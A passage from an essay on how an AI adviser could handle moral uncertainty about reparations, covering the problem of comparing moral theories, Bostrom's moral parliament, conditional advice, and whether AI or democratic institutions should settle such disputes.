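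In that case, however, the uncertainty is about an event. It is much less clear what would justify a credence of 40% in a theory of justice. The share of Americans who support cash payments is not the probability that they are right. If the AI based its credence on how often each view appears in its training data, groups that have published more would have more influence, and conquest has helped determine which groups those are.

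A well-known objection is that moral theories share no common scale. The weight *w* is an exchange rate within one theory, so it does not establish that a unit on that theory matters as much as a unit on the other, and neither theory includes a rate for converting between them. A weight above 35 would be enough if each unit on the claim theory mattered twice as much, but the weight would have to be above 80 if each unit mattered half as much.

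One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. But this makes the answer depend on which other options are available. With only two options, the future-only view gives the health programme 1 and the payment 0. The claim view does the reverse, whether *w* is 21 or 21,000, so the health programme always wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Suppose *w* is 100, and someone adds a stadium that is worth nothing on either view. The stadium takes the bottom place, which brings the other two options closer together on both scales. The payment then scores about 0.90 and the health programme 0.84, so adding a proposal that nobody supports has changed the recommendation. More refined methods equalise the spread of each theory's scores instead of the range, but anyone using them must also specify which options to include.

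The constraint adviser's view fits even less well, because it ranks debts ahead of welfare instead of scoring them. If the AI represents that priority as an infinite weight, even a 1% credence in the view decides every case in favour of paying the debt. If it uses a large finite weight, it replaces the constraint view with a weighing view that supporters of the constraint view reject.

### A parliament of theories

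In 2009, Nick Bostrom proposed a way to weigh moral theories without a common scale. In his moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and they bargain over what to do. In the version he first described, the option with the most votes wins, but delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives even a majority a reason to make deals. Yudkowsky's objection to letting a lottery settle failed negotiations applies to a different version, in which the lottery actually takes place.

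With 60 future-only delegates and 40 for the claim, the health programme wins a vote on the fund alone. Suppose the parliament must also decide whether to build a road through the burial grounds or take a detour around them. The future-only delegates prefer the road through the grounds by 2 units because it would shorten journeys, while the claim's delegates prefer the detour by 40. On the fund, the future-only delegates prefer the health programme by 20, and the claim's delegates, with *w* at 30, prefer the payment by 10.

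Both sides gain if they agree to vote for the health programme and the detour. The future-only delegates raise their chance of winning on the fund from 60% to 100%, worth 8 units to them, and give up a 60% chance of the road, worth 1.2. The claim's delegates give up a 40% chance of the payment, worth 4, and gain 24 on the burial grounds. Each side compares only its own stakes, so nobody has to convert one theory's units into the other's.

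This resembles real politics at its best, and it protects what matters most to the smaller side. But the bargain depends on the agenda, since the claim's delegates would have had nothing to trade if no road had been under discussion. More importantly, the delegates represent theories, not Mara's people, who might reject the trade because they regard the burial grounds as already theirs and see no reason to give up compensation to keep a road off them.

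### Conditional advice

The AI could instead tell the government which recommendation follows from which view, and leave the choice of view to the government.

| If the government thinks that... | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The seizure creates no claim today | Health programme |
| There is a claim, worth less than 20 units of welfare | Health programme |
| There is a claim, worth more than 20 units | Payment |
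| Debts come first, except in emergencies | Payment |

This shows officials that they only have to decide whether the claim is worth more than 20 units, without finding an exact value for *w*. The AI could add that a different forecast might also change the recommendation.

Conditional advice can also show that two parties disagree about something other than what they suppose. The UN committee's main argument starts from a present duty to end discrimination, so a lawyer could accept the American view on whether the slave trade was illegal and still reach the committee's conclusion. Although the United States and the committee seem to be arguing about that legal question, they most need to settle whether the duty to end discrimination requires reparations or only fair treatment from now on.

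Neuman worries that models "produce polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". Conditional advice makes that less likely because it presents each answer separately, with the belief that supports it.

The approach has weaknesses. Whoever writes the list decides which views get a row. An official who already wants the health programme can choose the row that supports it, though they will at least have to defend the belief in that row in public. Also, some premises do not deserve equal treatment. If the archives show that soldiers cleared the land, the AI should not offer "if the families left willingly" as a reasonable alternative.

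Many people also want help choosing between the rows. A citizen with a vote next week may find four conditional recommendations no easier to use than the original question. The AI could first ask whether she thinks the state would owe anything even if the payment did no more good than another use of the money. If she says yes, it could ask how much good she would give up to see the debt paid. It could also test her answers on other cases, such as Wenar's two equally prosperous groups or the charity treasurer who finds someone else's $5,000. This would help her work out her own view without having to accept the AI's.

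### Who has the authority to settle it?

Even if an AI had the right theory of justice, it might not be entitled to decide what the state does. Citizens and Mara's people must live with the result. They can vote out a government or appeal a court's ruling, but nobody elected the AI, and it cannot make amends if it is wrong. On this view, the AI should supply facts and arguments and leave the decision to a legitimate political process.

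Officials can reject an AI's advice, just as they can reject an economist's, but one AI can advise far more people. When a human adviser is mistaken, there are usually rivals who make different mistakes. If the treasury, the people's lawyers and most voters all consult the same model, its private estimate of *w* could settle the matter before anyone has voted.

An AI that defers to a legitimate process still has to choose which one. The General Assembly voted for slavery reparations by 123 to 3, while the British public opposes them by more than two to one. In a national referendum, Mara's people would be a small minority, and everyone else would vote on whether to pay a debt out of their own taxes. Courts normally do not let a debtor decide whether the debt exists. The UN committee wants people of African descent to lead the design of reparations, but a taxpayer could object that this lets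 the creditor set the amount.

Majorities can also be badly wrong. In the spring of 1942, according to Henderson, 93% of Americans thought it right to move "Japanese aliens" away from the West Coast, and 1% thought it wrong. The government detained about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens. In 2025, only 13% of Americans thought the detention was justifiable. An assistant that deferred to public opinion in 1942 would have endorsed the policy.

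Congress eventually corrected the injustice in 1988, when it apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving detainee, which 64% of Americans now approve of. This is evidence for leaving such matters to democratic argument, but the correction took 46 years. The payments totalled $1.6 billion, enough for 80,000 people, so about a third of those detained received nothing.

The strongest objection to neutrality is also about delay. If nobody decides, whoever holds the land keeps it. If the state earns $1 million a year from the site, it gets another $1 million each year that its advisers call the question controversial and recommend further discussion, while Mara's people get nothing. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to honour existing boundaries and institutions as part of respecting people with different values. This is sensible for a system used around the world, but a people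 whose complaint is about a boundary would see it as favouring the other side.

A defender of neutrality can reply that it would be worse for an assistant to side with claimants whenever a dispute was unresolved, because it would then favour anyone who made a claim, including people whose claims were false. The settlers' descendants, for example, might claim compensation for a raid that never happened. Existing institutions also protect people who have little else, such as the residents who bought houses on the site in good faith.

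This reply is a good reason for the AI not to presume that the claim is valid, but it does not justify treating the present arrangement as needing no defence. The AI can list inaction as one of the options, estimate the losses it causes and name who bears them. It can also point out when a process excludes one of the parties, or when a state cites missing evidence while keeping its own archives closed. The UN committee asks states to open such archives and does not want the difficulty of proving old losses to prevent reparations. The AI could help both sides use the records without taking a position on how much anyone is owed.

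Some states have given the question to a body that neither side controls. New Zealand created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate Māori claims that the Crown had broken its treaty obligations. The tribunal hears evidence and mostly makes recommendations, and the government then negotiates with the claimants. In 1998 Ngāi Tahu, whose lands Waldron had in mind when he first wrote about supersession, accepted a settlement that included an apology and NZ$170 million. An AI could help such a body by searching archives, estimating losses under each side's assumptions and showing where the two sides' figures differ. It would still have to disclose the assumptions behind its own estimates, because both sides might otherwise rely on them and mistake a disputed judgement about the past for a calculation.
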